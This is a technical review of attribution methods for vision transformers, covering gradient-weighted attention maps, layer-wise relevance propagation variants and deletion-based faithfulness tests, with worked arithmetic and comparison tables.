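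Apart from an adjustment to the attention weights, BiCAM multiplies attention by its gradient and keeps the sign. In the two-head example, the sums for "dog" are 0.4 for patch $a$ and −0.4 for patch $b$, and those for "cat" are the reverse. If $b$ shows a cat, the dog map marks it as evidence against "dog". BiCAM counts only information that passes directly from a patch to the class token in each block, so it does not trace information that first went through another patch.

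Su and Luo compared BiCAM with Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method and with AGCAM, a 2024 method that also weights attention by gradients but replaces the softmax with a sigmoid. They measured faithfulness as the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first.

| Method | Overlap, ImageNet | Overlap, VOC | Faithfulness, ImageNet | Faithfulness, VOC |
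|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| 2020 method | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.542 | 0.370 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

The VOC overlap for BiCAM uses only its positive values. Su and Luo also compared the negative values with the other labelled objects in the image. The overlap was 0.259 on VOC and 0.114 on COCO, so the negative regions match those objects only loosely.

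The 2020 method's 0.203 on ImageNet is far below the 61.95% that Chefer and colleagues measured, and the threshold probably explains much of the gap. Su and Luo rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and kept pixels above 0.5. With the 2020 method, this selected small areas that lay 91% within the object but covered only 22% of it. BiCAM's masks on ImageNet covered 93% of the object, but only 59% of the mask area was on the object. If a map keeps negative values, rescaling moves its original zero above 0, so a threshold of 0.5 can include patches with little or no evidence.

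BiCAM's settings also favour localization over faithfulness. The method divides attention scores by a temperature before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly. On VOC, raising the temperature from 2 to 3 lowered overlap from 0.370 to 0.206 but raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490. Using all 12 blocks instead of eight also lowered overlap, to 0.284, and raised faithfulness slightly, to 0.475. Su and Luo chose the settings with the best overlap on one of the datasets they used for the final comparison.

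They also used the ratio of positive to negative evidence to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. The ratio rose under all three attacks they tested. But their detection score is the difference between the ratios for the altered image and the clean original, and someone checking an unfamiliar image would not have the original.

### GradSkip: weights that depend on the image

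Rollout weights all heads equally and gives equal weight to attention and the residual connection. GradSkip, which Buratti and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces these fixed weights with values computed for each image.

Half of a head's weight comes from how strongly it attends to patches with large gradients. The other half comes from its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a head concentrates its attention on a few patches. For the residual connection, the method multiplies the patch vectors leaving a block, $O^\ell$, by their gradients and adds up the absolute values. It does the same with the vectors entering the block, $O^{\ell-1}$, using the same gradients:

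$$\beta_\ell = \frac{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^\ell|}{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^\ell| + \sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^{\ell-1}|}$$

A share $\beta_\ell$ of each patch's relevance then passes back through attention to other patches, and the rest stays where it is. Buratti and colleagues intend a block that barely changes its input to send most relevance along the residual connection. But if $O^\ell$ is the block's full output, as they describe it, the formula does not do this. When a block changes nothing, the two sums are equal and $\beta_\ell$ is one half, as in rollout.

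A second problem is GradSkip's starting point, the size of each patch's vector and gradient in the last layer. If the classifier uses only the class token, those gradients are zero at the last block's output, so the published formula divides zero by zero. The experiments presumably used vectors from an earlier point or a model that pools its patches. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the class token, as the method does, may lose information that matters to a standard ViT.

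On 5,000 ImageNet images and a ViT-Base, the area under GradSkip's insertion curve exceeded the area under its deletion curve by 0.45 when the average colour replaced the removed pixels. The difference was 0.43 for MUTEX, which builds masks from the attention matrices and measures their effect on the output, and 0.29 for Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method. GradSkip's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 86.8% of images, compared with 86.1% for MUTEX and 76.8% for the 2020 method. GradSkip needed 69 billion arithmetic operations per map, while MUTEX needed about 1,003 billion and the 2020 method 378 billion.

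GradSkip's faithfulness score depends heavily on its settings. The method sets the gradient half of a head's weight to zero if the head's gradient measure is below a quarter of the highest in its layer. Without that cut-off, its score falls from 0.45 to 0.37, below MUTEX and level with Finer-CAM. Weighting the heads by gradients alone lowers it to 0.35, and weighting them by the Gini coefficient alone lowers it to 0.33. Buratti and colleagues selected these settings on ImageNet validation images with the same model, and the best scores from that search are identical to the reported results, so the tuning and test images were probably the same. They tuned the competing methods too, but the small lead over MUTEX may not hold on new images. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, GradSkip scored 0.49 and MUTEX scored 0.46.

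## Propagating relevance through every layer

Gradient-weighted attention maps skip the feed-forward layers, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers every operation in the network, in principle down to single pixels. LRP was designed for earlier image classifiers and did not transfer easily to transformers. In 2020 tests by Chefer and colleagues, plain LRP did worse than raw attention. Since then, researchers have mostly looked for better rules for the operations that cause the problems.

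### The conservation rule

LRP begins by assigning the class score $y^c$ to the output as its relevance. Each layer then passes its relevance to the layer before it, and the total stays the same:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = y^c$$

In a linear layer, output $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$. The basic rule divides the output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

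$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and prevents division by zero. The bias $b_j$ receives a share of the relevance as if it were another input. An activation function has a single input for each output, so it passes relevance back unchanged.

For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and −2 contribute 6 and −2, which gives an output of 4. If the output's relevance is also 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. The negative value means the second input lowered the output. Setting the first input to zero would reduce the output by 6, so in this linear case an input's relevance equals the effect of removing it.

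### Where transformers break the rule

In a linear layer without a bias, the basic rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, but this calculation goes wrong in several other transformer operations.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. A weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 for the weight and 2 for the value, for a total of 4, twice the product.

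The softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for the whole output. A rule that assigns all the relevance to the inputs may give some to an input of zero, and the next step back then divides by a number close to zero. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested two such rules on a language model and got relevances between $-10^{15}$ and $10^{15}$. With the paper's own rule, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

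Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. The inputs' relevances therefore almost cancel. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much survives, where $\delta$ is a small constant that the layer adds to the variance:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x]+\delta}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

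With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance is left.

Propagating relevance through a residual connection preserves the total, but the share assigned to each branch can become very large. In an example by Chefer and colleagues, one branch has the value $e^a$ and the other $1-e^a$, so they sum to 1. If that sum has a relevance of 1, the relevance is divided in proportion to the two values. For $a = 5$, the branches receive about 148.4 and −147.4.

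Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method rescales the relevance of the two branches according to their absolute totals, which gives 0.502 and 0.498 in this example. Both values are now small, but the second is positive even though that branch lowered the sum.

### Holding attention and normalization constant

An early use of LRP on transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), measured the relevance of attention heads but did not propagate it back to the input. Ali and colleagues did so by treating the attention weights and the normalization layers' scaling factors as constants while computing the explanation. This makes attention a fixed weighted sum of values and normalization a fixed linear map. In code, the method blocks the gradient through those quantities and multiplies the input by the gradient that remains. Later papers call it CP-LRP.

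Because the attention weights are held fixed, queries and keys receive no relevance. The heatmap shows which patches supplied the content, but not what made the model attend to them. For example, if a dog's collar, detected in an early block, makes the class token attend to the dog's face in a later block, the collar receives no relevance for that effect.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on text, molecules and handwritten digits represented as graphs, but not on an ImageNet vision transformer. For sentences from film reviews, they restored words in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Plain gradient times input scored 0.847, and holding both the attention weights and the normalization factors constant raised this to 0.908. Nearly all the improvement came from the normalization factors, which gave 0.907 when only they were held constant,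 compared with 0.855 for the attention weights alone.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the feed-forward layers.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to assign relevance to queries and keys too. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If a weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, each factor receives 1.

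For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation around the actual inputs. Let $x_i$ be an input, $s_i$ the corresponding output and $R'_i$ the relevance arriving at that output. Then

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Given inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.76 goes to a bias term in the approximation. AttnLRP thus avoids the explosion by leaving some relevance at the softmax, so that relevance never reaches the image.

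Vision transformers needed one more change, the γ-rule, because their gradients are noisy. The rule increases the positive weights in a linear layer by a fraction γ before dividing the relevance among the inputs. In the earlier linear example, γ = 0.25 turns the contributions of 6 and −2 into 7.5 and −2. The inputs then receive relevance of 5.45 and −1.45, which still sums to 4.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on ViT-B/16 by removing image regions in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measuring the area between the resulting curves.

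| Method | Area between the curves (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 0.27 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. KernelSHAP hides many combinations of regions to estimate Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region to every possible combination of the others.

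The γ-rule accounts for most of AttnLRP's lead. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's new rules for attention added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that accurate results on vision transformers depend on adjusting γ.

### Relevance at the position embeddings

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier LRP methods assign relevance to a patch's content and drop the share belonging to its position embedding. For example, if content contributes 0.3 and position 0.7 to an entry of a patch token, a relevance of 2 splits into 0.6 for content and 1.4 for position, and these methods discard the 1.4.

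Their method recovers this share. It also has rules for rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer. The final heatmap adds each patch's positive relevance from content and position and leaves out negative values, so it no longer sums to the class score.

They tested three sizes of DeiT with maps of the predicted class:

| Model | Method | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
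|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | With positions | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Small | With positions | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| Base | With positions | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |

Adding positional relevance consistently helped identify unimportant patches. The results for the most important patches were mixed, with the Base model doing worse on positive perturbation for maps of the correct class (9.2 against 8.0). Bakish and colleagues observed that positional relevance spreads over whole objects, while AttnLRP selects scattered patches. This could explain both the better overlap and the mixed results. The perturbation tests also check positional relevance only indirectly, because masking a patch's pixels leaves its position embedding in place.

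### When LRP disagrees with removing one input

A direct way to measure an input's importance is to remove it and record how much the output falls. This leave-one-out score needs a separate run of the model for every input, so LRP would be a useful shortcut if it gave similar scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why it often doesn't.

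Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product can make the result depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Take $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. If a program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, $x_3$ receives 12 and the other two inputs split the remaining 12, so the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, and every input has a leave-one-out score of 24 in both, since setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

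AttnLRP's softmax rule uses a linear approximation, which describes small changes, but removing a token can be a large change. When several tokens have large, similar inputs to the softmax, the rule may assign little relevance to a token whose removal would change the output substantially.

To measure the effect of the softmax rule, You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which avoids the softmax. They used BERT, a language model, on short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The correlations in the table are with leave-one-out scores, and the last two columns give the area between the two removal curves.

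| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Area, SST | Area, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Avoiding the softmax more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out on short sentences, mostly because of the middle and later layers, but made almost no difference on full reviews. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference, because on full reviews its ranking did much worse than that of either LRP method when words were removed cumulatively. One likely reason is that a long review often repeats its verdict, so removing any single word changes little.

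The image evidence comes from a small model trained on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels. The model has 85% accuracy and uses no softmax in its attention. Without the softmax, the program can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. AttnLRP's maps for the two orders correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores.

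The equal-split problem is arithmetic, so it applies to any model that uses the rule. But a standard ViT has a softmax between the two products, which rules out the reordering in the digit experiment. The BERT correlations may not carry over either. Neighbouring patches often contain similar information, so an image may behave more like a full review than a short sentence. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored slightly above CP-LRP, although that test removed regions cumulatively.

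### HiLRP and hierarchical transformers

Swin and similar models contain operations that AttnLRP has no rules for, such as merging neighbouring tokens and shifting attention windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, published in September, reduce these operations to four types:

- linear maps, which use the γ-rule;
- products of two activations, where one factor is held constant, as in CP-LRP;
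- normalization and gating, where the divisor or gate is held constant;
- rearrangements, where relevance moves with the number it belongs to.

Swin's patch merging joins four token vectors end to end and applies a linear map, so propagating relevance through it takes only the linear rule and a rearrangement. Each step conserves relevance, except for what biases and stabilizing constants absorb, so any sequence of steps does too. The program also stops if it reaches a normalization layer without a rule, because such a layer can reduce relevance to zero without causing an error.

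The next table compares HiLRP with AttnLRP run without rules for the additional operations. The sum is the total relevance at the pixels divided by the class score, so a value of 1 means relevance is exactly conserved.

| Model | AttnLRP, pointing game | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing game | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
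| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

AttnLRP's relevance sums are clearly wrong, but its maps usually peak on the object. HiLRP's are better but still far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers and claim exact conservation only at the token level.

Nishankar and colleagues' full benchmark covers 14 other methods and 10 architectures, including two convolutional networks on which they did not run HiLRP. On the eight transformers, HiLRP's pointing-game scores average 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP and 0.87 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on Swin but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention without a softmax. HiLRP's scores vary more than LIME's in their table, although Nishankar and colleagues describe HiLRP's as the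 least variable. HiLRP ranges from 0.70 on ViT-B to 0.98, while LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on partly hidden images, ranges from 0.80 to 0.90. The pointing game is an easy test on ImageNet, where objects are large and central enough that a fixed bright spot in the middle nearly always scores a hit.

Agreement with Shapley values is a more demanding test. On 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.53 for Swin-T, 0.53 for PVT-v2 and 0.42 for EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. The uncertainty is about 0.06 either way, so only the difference for EfficientViT-B2 is clear.

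### DAVE and patch-grid artifacts

LRP can produce pixel-level maps, but on vision transformers these often show a grid pattern along the patch borders. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, addressed this in February by separating the input gradient into two parts. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input, plus a bias: $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. The derivative is then

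$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X$$

The first term describes the layer's operation on this input. The second describes how that operation would change if the input changed, and it can amplify tiny differences. DAVE drops the second term. For attention and normalization, this means treating the weights and scaling factors as constants, as Ali and colleagues do. DAVE also drops the term for activation functions.

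The grid pattern remains after this step. To remove it, DAVE repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image with random flips, small shifts, rotations of up to 20 degrees and added noise. It moves the results back into the original position, averages them and multiplies the average by the original image. The patch grid stays still while the objects move, so after realignment the grid patterns fall in different places and average out. The final map is not an exact breakdown of the original score, because its weights come from the altered copies.

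Wróbel and colleagues tested localization on mosaics of four images from different classes. The grid score is the percentage of positive relevance that falls on the image of the class being explained, so a uniform map would score 25. The box score is the energy-based pointing game score on ordinary photographs, in percent.

| Model | AttnLRP, grid | 2020 method, grid | DAVE, grid | AttnLRP, box | 2020 method, box | DAVE, box |
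|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| DeiT-III-B | 53.8 | 52.3 | 65.8 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO-B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 83.4 |

DAVE had the best grid score on every model, with the largest lead on DeiT-III. It also improved the grid score of a B-cos transformer, a model designed to supply its own explanations, from 79.7 to 84.0. These tests compare complete methods, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from dropping the second term and how much from averaging 50 copies.

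To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed the pixels ranked least important first, and the class probability stayed highest with DAVE's ranking. This shows that DAVE identifies pixels the model doesn't need, but not that its highest-scoring pixels matter most.

### Whether a conserved total is evidence of faithfulness

Conservation constrains the sum of a heatmap but not how the relevance is distributed. A map that placed the whole class score on one corner patch would still conserve it. In the three-factor example, (6, 6, 12) and (12, 6, 6) both sum to 24, but they assign the most relevance to different inputs.

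The experiments also show little connection between conserving relevance and being faithful to the model. In Ali and colleagues' digit model, the totals from plain gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, while CP-LRP's totals followed it closely. Yet when the researchers restored regions in order of relevance, the two methods scored 0.942 and 0.948, respectively. Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for CP-LRP, but AttnLRP was slightly more faithful on ViT-B/16 in Achtibat and colleagues' test. Integrated gradients is designed so that its values sum to the change in score from a blank image, but their correlation with Shapley values was only 0.19 on Swin-T and 0.28 on PVT-v2. Grad-CAM has no such constraint, and its correlations were much higher.

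Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless use conservation as a main criterion, partly because a common faithfulness measure, the correlation between heatmap scores and the effect of masking, showed no clear difference between the methods on their models. Average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, with a typical variation of 0.23 between images. But HiLRP's rules were chosen to conserve relevance, so its success on that criterion is not independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

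Conservation is more useful for finding errors. If a method is supposed to divide the class score but its values sum to zero, as AttnLRP's did on PVT-v2, at least one layer needs a different rule, even if the heatmap highlights the object.

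## Testing whether a transformer heatmap is faithful

A heatmap with a conserved total isn't necessarily faithful, so most researchers test heatmaps by removing parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changes. For a transformer, the result depends heavily on how those parts are removed.

### A deletion test by hand

Suppose a model gives "dog" a score of 0.9, and removing patches 1, 2, 3 and 4 lowers it by 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, respectively. If a heatmap ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, removing them in that order gives scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.25. If it ranks them 2, 1, 3, the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.35. A lower mean indicates a more faithful heatmap, so the first ranking is better.

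The test uses only the order in which the heatmap ranks the patches. Values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 therefore produce the same result as 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, although the first map shows a single dominant patch and the second is nearly flat.

### SaCo: counting the size of the mistakes

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a score called SaCo that also uses the heatmap's values. It sorts the pixels by heatmap value and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour, restoring the others, and records the drop in confidence $d_i$. With $s_i$ for the sum of the heatmap values in group $i$, and the groups numbered from highest to lowest, the score is

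$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The metric adds the difference in heatmap value for each pair in the right order and subtracts it for each pair in the wrong order. The result lies between −1 and 1, and random heatmaps score zero on average.

Suppose two heatmaps of the four patches above both wrongly rank patch 2 above patch 1. One gives patches 1 to 4 the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Both score 0.35 in the deletion test. With each patch as a group, the first has a SaCo score of (3.3 − 0.1)/3.4 = 0.94 and the second (2.3 − 0.6)/2.9 = 0.59, because the second puts patch 2 further above patch 1. But any heatmap that ranks every group correctly scores 1, whatever its values, so the sharp map and the nearly flat one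 still tie.

The table gives SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
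| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The 2021 method scored highest throughout, but with 20 groups ATTCAT, which combines token vectors, gradients and attention, scored almost as high. Gradients made the largest difference. With 10 groups, multiplying the last block's attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all the blocks without gradients raised it only to 0.25. CP-LRP scored no better than a random map, although its basic version nearly matched the 2021 method in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test.

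Wu and colleagues also found that several older tests could not reliably distinguish random heatmaps from real ones. For one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by the 2020 method, raw attention or random numbers. The random map's effect was probably so large largely because it had a separate value for each pixel, so removing 30% of the pixels damaged all 196 patches. Removing 30% of whole patches would have left 137 intact.

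### Grey pixels, zeroed tokens and dropped tokens

A patch of grey or black pixels still becomes a token, and the model processes it like any other. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a mask blacked out a goldfish but left its surroundings visible. The black area had the outline of a fish, and ViT-B/16 still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, compared with 0.998 for the full image. Adding random noise to the black area lowered the probability to 0.005.

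Setting the token's vector to zero erases the patch's content but leaves the token in the attention step. Suppose a token's query has a score of 1 with each of three patches before the softmax, and zeroing one patch changes its score to 0. The zeroed patch still receives 16% of the attention, and the other two receive 42% each. Removing that patch's token instead would give the other two 50% each.

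*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends dropping tokens for this reason. The model then performs no computation on the missing region, and the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings. Attention masking has the same effect on the remaining tokens because it sets the missing patch's attention score to a large negative number in every block, which makes its attention weight zero. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that ViTs still classified correctly with tokens dropped, while a convolutional ResNet-50 misclassified versions with masked pixels. Those examples change both the model and the removal method, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

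An image with dropped tokens is still unfamiliar input for a model trained only on complete images. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed random patches in several ways and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most methods kept the predictions close when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, predictions stayed close only if the model had been fine-tuned on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, masking attention and setting the patch's pixels to zero worked about equally well, so training mattered more than the removal method.

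### When the model hardly needs the missing patches

This fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce its full-image prediction from whatever patches remain, which can leave a deletion test with little change to measure. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, deleting patches in random order gave an area of 0.951, so the probability of the correct class stayed high until almost no patches remained. The table also includes scores for abnormal images from MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays.

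| Order of patches | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Last-block attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| LRP, Chefer and colleagues' code | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
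| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

On ImageNette, the best insertion score is only 0.034 better than that of random order. The deletion scores are more spread out, and the deletion scores on MURA even more so. The Grad-CAM row follows the usual practice of using the normalized input to the last attention step. On ImageNette, its deletion score is close to random and its insertion score is worse than random, but on MURA it clearly beats random order.

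### ViT Shapley

Patches often duplicate each other's evidence, so removing one patch at a time is misleading. Suppose either of two patches on a dog's face is enough for a score of 0.9, and the score falls to 0.2 when both are removed. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each patch a value of zero. Each patch adds 0.7 when the other is absent and nothing when it is present, so the Shapley value of each is the average, 0.35.

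An exact calculation for 196 patches would need $2^{196}$ combinations. ViT Shapley, the method that Covert and colleagues introduced, trains a second vision transformer to estimate the values $\phi_i$ directly. Training repeatedly hides a random set of patches and runs the fine-tuned classifier on the visible set $S$, which gives a class probability $v(S)$. It then adjusts the second model to reduce

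$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

The values must also sum to the probability for the full image minus the probability for no patches. When the sets are sampled correctly, the exact Shapley values minimize this error, so training doesn't require computing them in advance.

Training ViT Shapley took about 0.8 days for ImageNette and 2.5 days for MURA. It could then explain an image for all classes in 10 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for RISE, which averages predictions over thousands of random masks. KernelSHAP took between 30 minutes and two hours per image to converge. ViT Shapley's estimates had a correlation with KernelSHAP's converged values of nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes.

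Su and Luo left ViT Shapley out of their BiCAM comparison because it could not scale to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also cited its faithfulness score of "only 0.294" on ImageNette, which matches the difference between its insertion and deletion scores in the table. That score can't be compared with BiCAM's 0.382 on ImageNet, because ImageNette leaves little room for any method to improve on random order.

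### ViT-CX and TIS

ViT-CX is one of two other methods that build a heatmap by removing parts of the image, without training a second model. It takes the patch vectors after the attention step of a late block and turns each of their 768 coordinates into a mask over the image. Many of these masks are nearly identical, so the method merges similar ones, which leaves about 63 on ViT-B/16. It multiplies the image by each mask, adds noise to the hidden areas and records the class probability. A pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of these probabilities, weighted by how visible the pixel was under each mask.

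That sum needs a correction when hiding patches barely changes the model's output. If the model gives every masked image a probability of about 0.95, a pixel visible in 40 masks scores 38 and one visible in 20 scores 19, regardless of what the pixels show. Xie and colleagues found that the average probability across masks exceeded 0.9 for 21% of ImageNet validation images. ViT-CX therefore divides each pixel's sum by the number of masks in which the pixel was visible. Removing this step raised the deletion area on DeiT-B from 0.211 to 0.303, while removing the noise correction instead raised it to 0.281.

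On ViT-B/16, ViT-CX had the lowest area under the deletion curve (0.161) and the highest area under the insertion curve (0.620) of 12 methods, compared with 0.201 and 0.542 for the 2020 method. ViT-CX took about a second per map on DeiT-B. It also works on Swin because it doesn't need a class token.

*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIS, which drops tokens instead of altering pixels. TIS groups the patch activations from all layers into 1,024 patterns. For each pattern, it keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values, runs the model on only those tokens, and uses the class probability as the pattern's weight. Like ViT-CX, it corrects for how often each patch was visible.

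On ViT-B, when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, insertion minus deletion was 0.42 for TIS, 0.28 for the 2020 method and 0.11 for integrated gradients. When it replaced them with a blurred image, integrated gradients led with 0.38, and TIS scored 0.28. Integrated gradients also had the best deletion scores under every replacement. In a photograph of a jacamar, removing the pixels it ranked highest quickly lowered the class score, but those pixels were scattered across the image and a person could still recognize the bird.

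Buratti and colleagues counted about 17,800 billion arithmetic operations per TIS map, compared with 4,900 billion for ViT-CX and 378 billion for the 2020 method. TIS still works well with 128 patterns, which would cut most of the computation. The faithfulness scores that Buratti and colleagues list for TIS and ViT-CX are identical to those in the TIS paper, so they probably aren't an independent replication.

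### Do these methods win because they optimize the test?

ViT Shapley's training partly matches the deletion test. It learns to predict the class probability for random sets of visible patches, and the test measures the same probability for the sets that a ranking produces. The same fine-tuned classifier supplied the probabilities in both. More accurate Shapley values, computed by running KernelSHAP to convergence, did better still. Their deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.589 on 100 ImageNette images, compared with 0.691 for ViT Shapley in the full test.

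Covert and colleagues checked whether ViT Shapley's lead depended on sharing a classifier. They trained a separate one on incomplete images, and ViT Shapley still came first. When they retrained a model on images from which each method had removed its top patches, several other methods outperformed ViT Shapley on deletion. They attribute this to the new model learning from the shape and position of the gaps. Without position embeddings, removing ViT Shapley's top patches again reduced accuracy fastest while few patches were missing.

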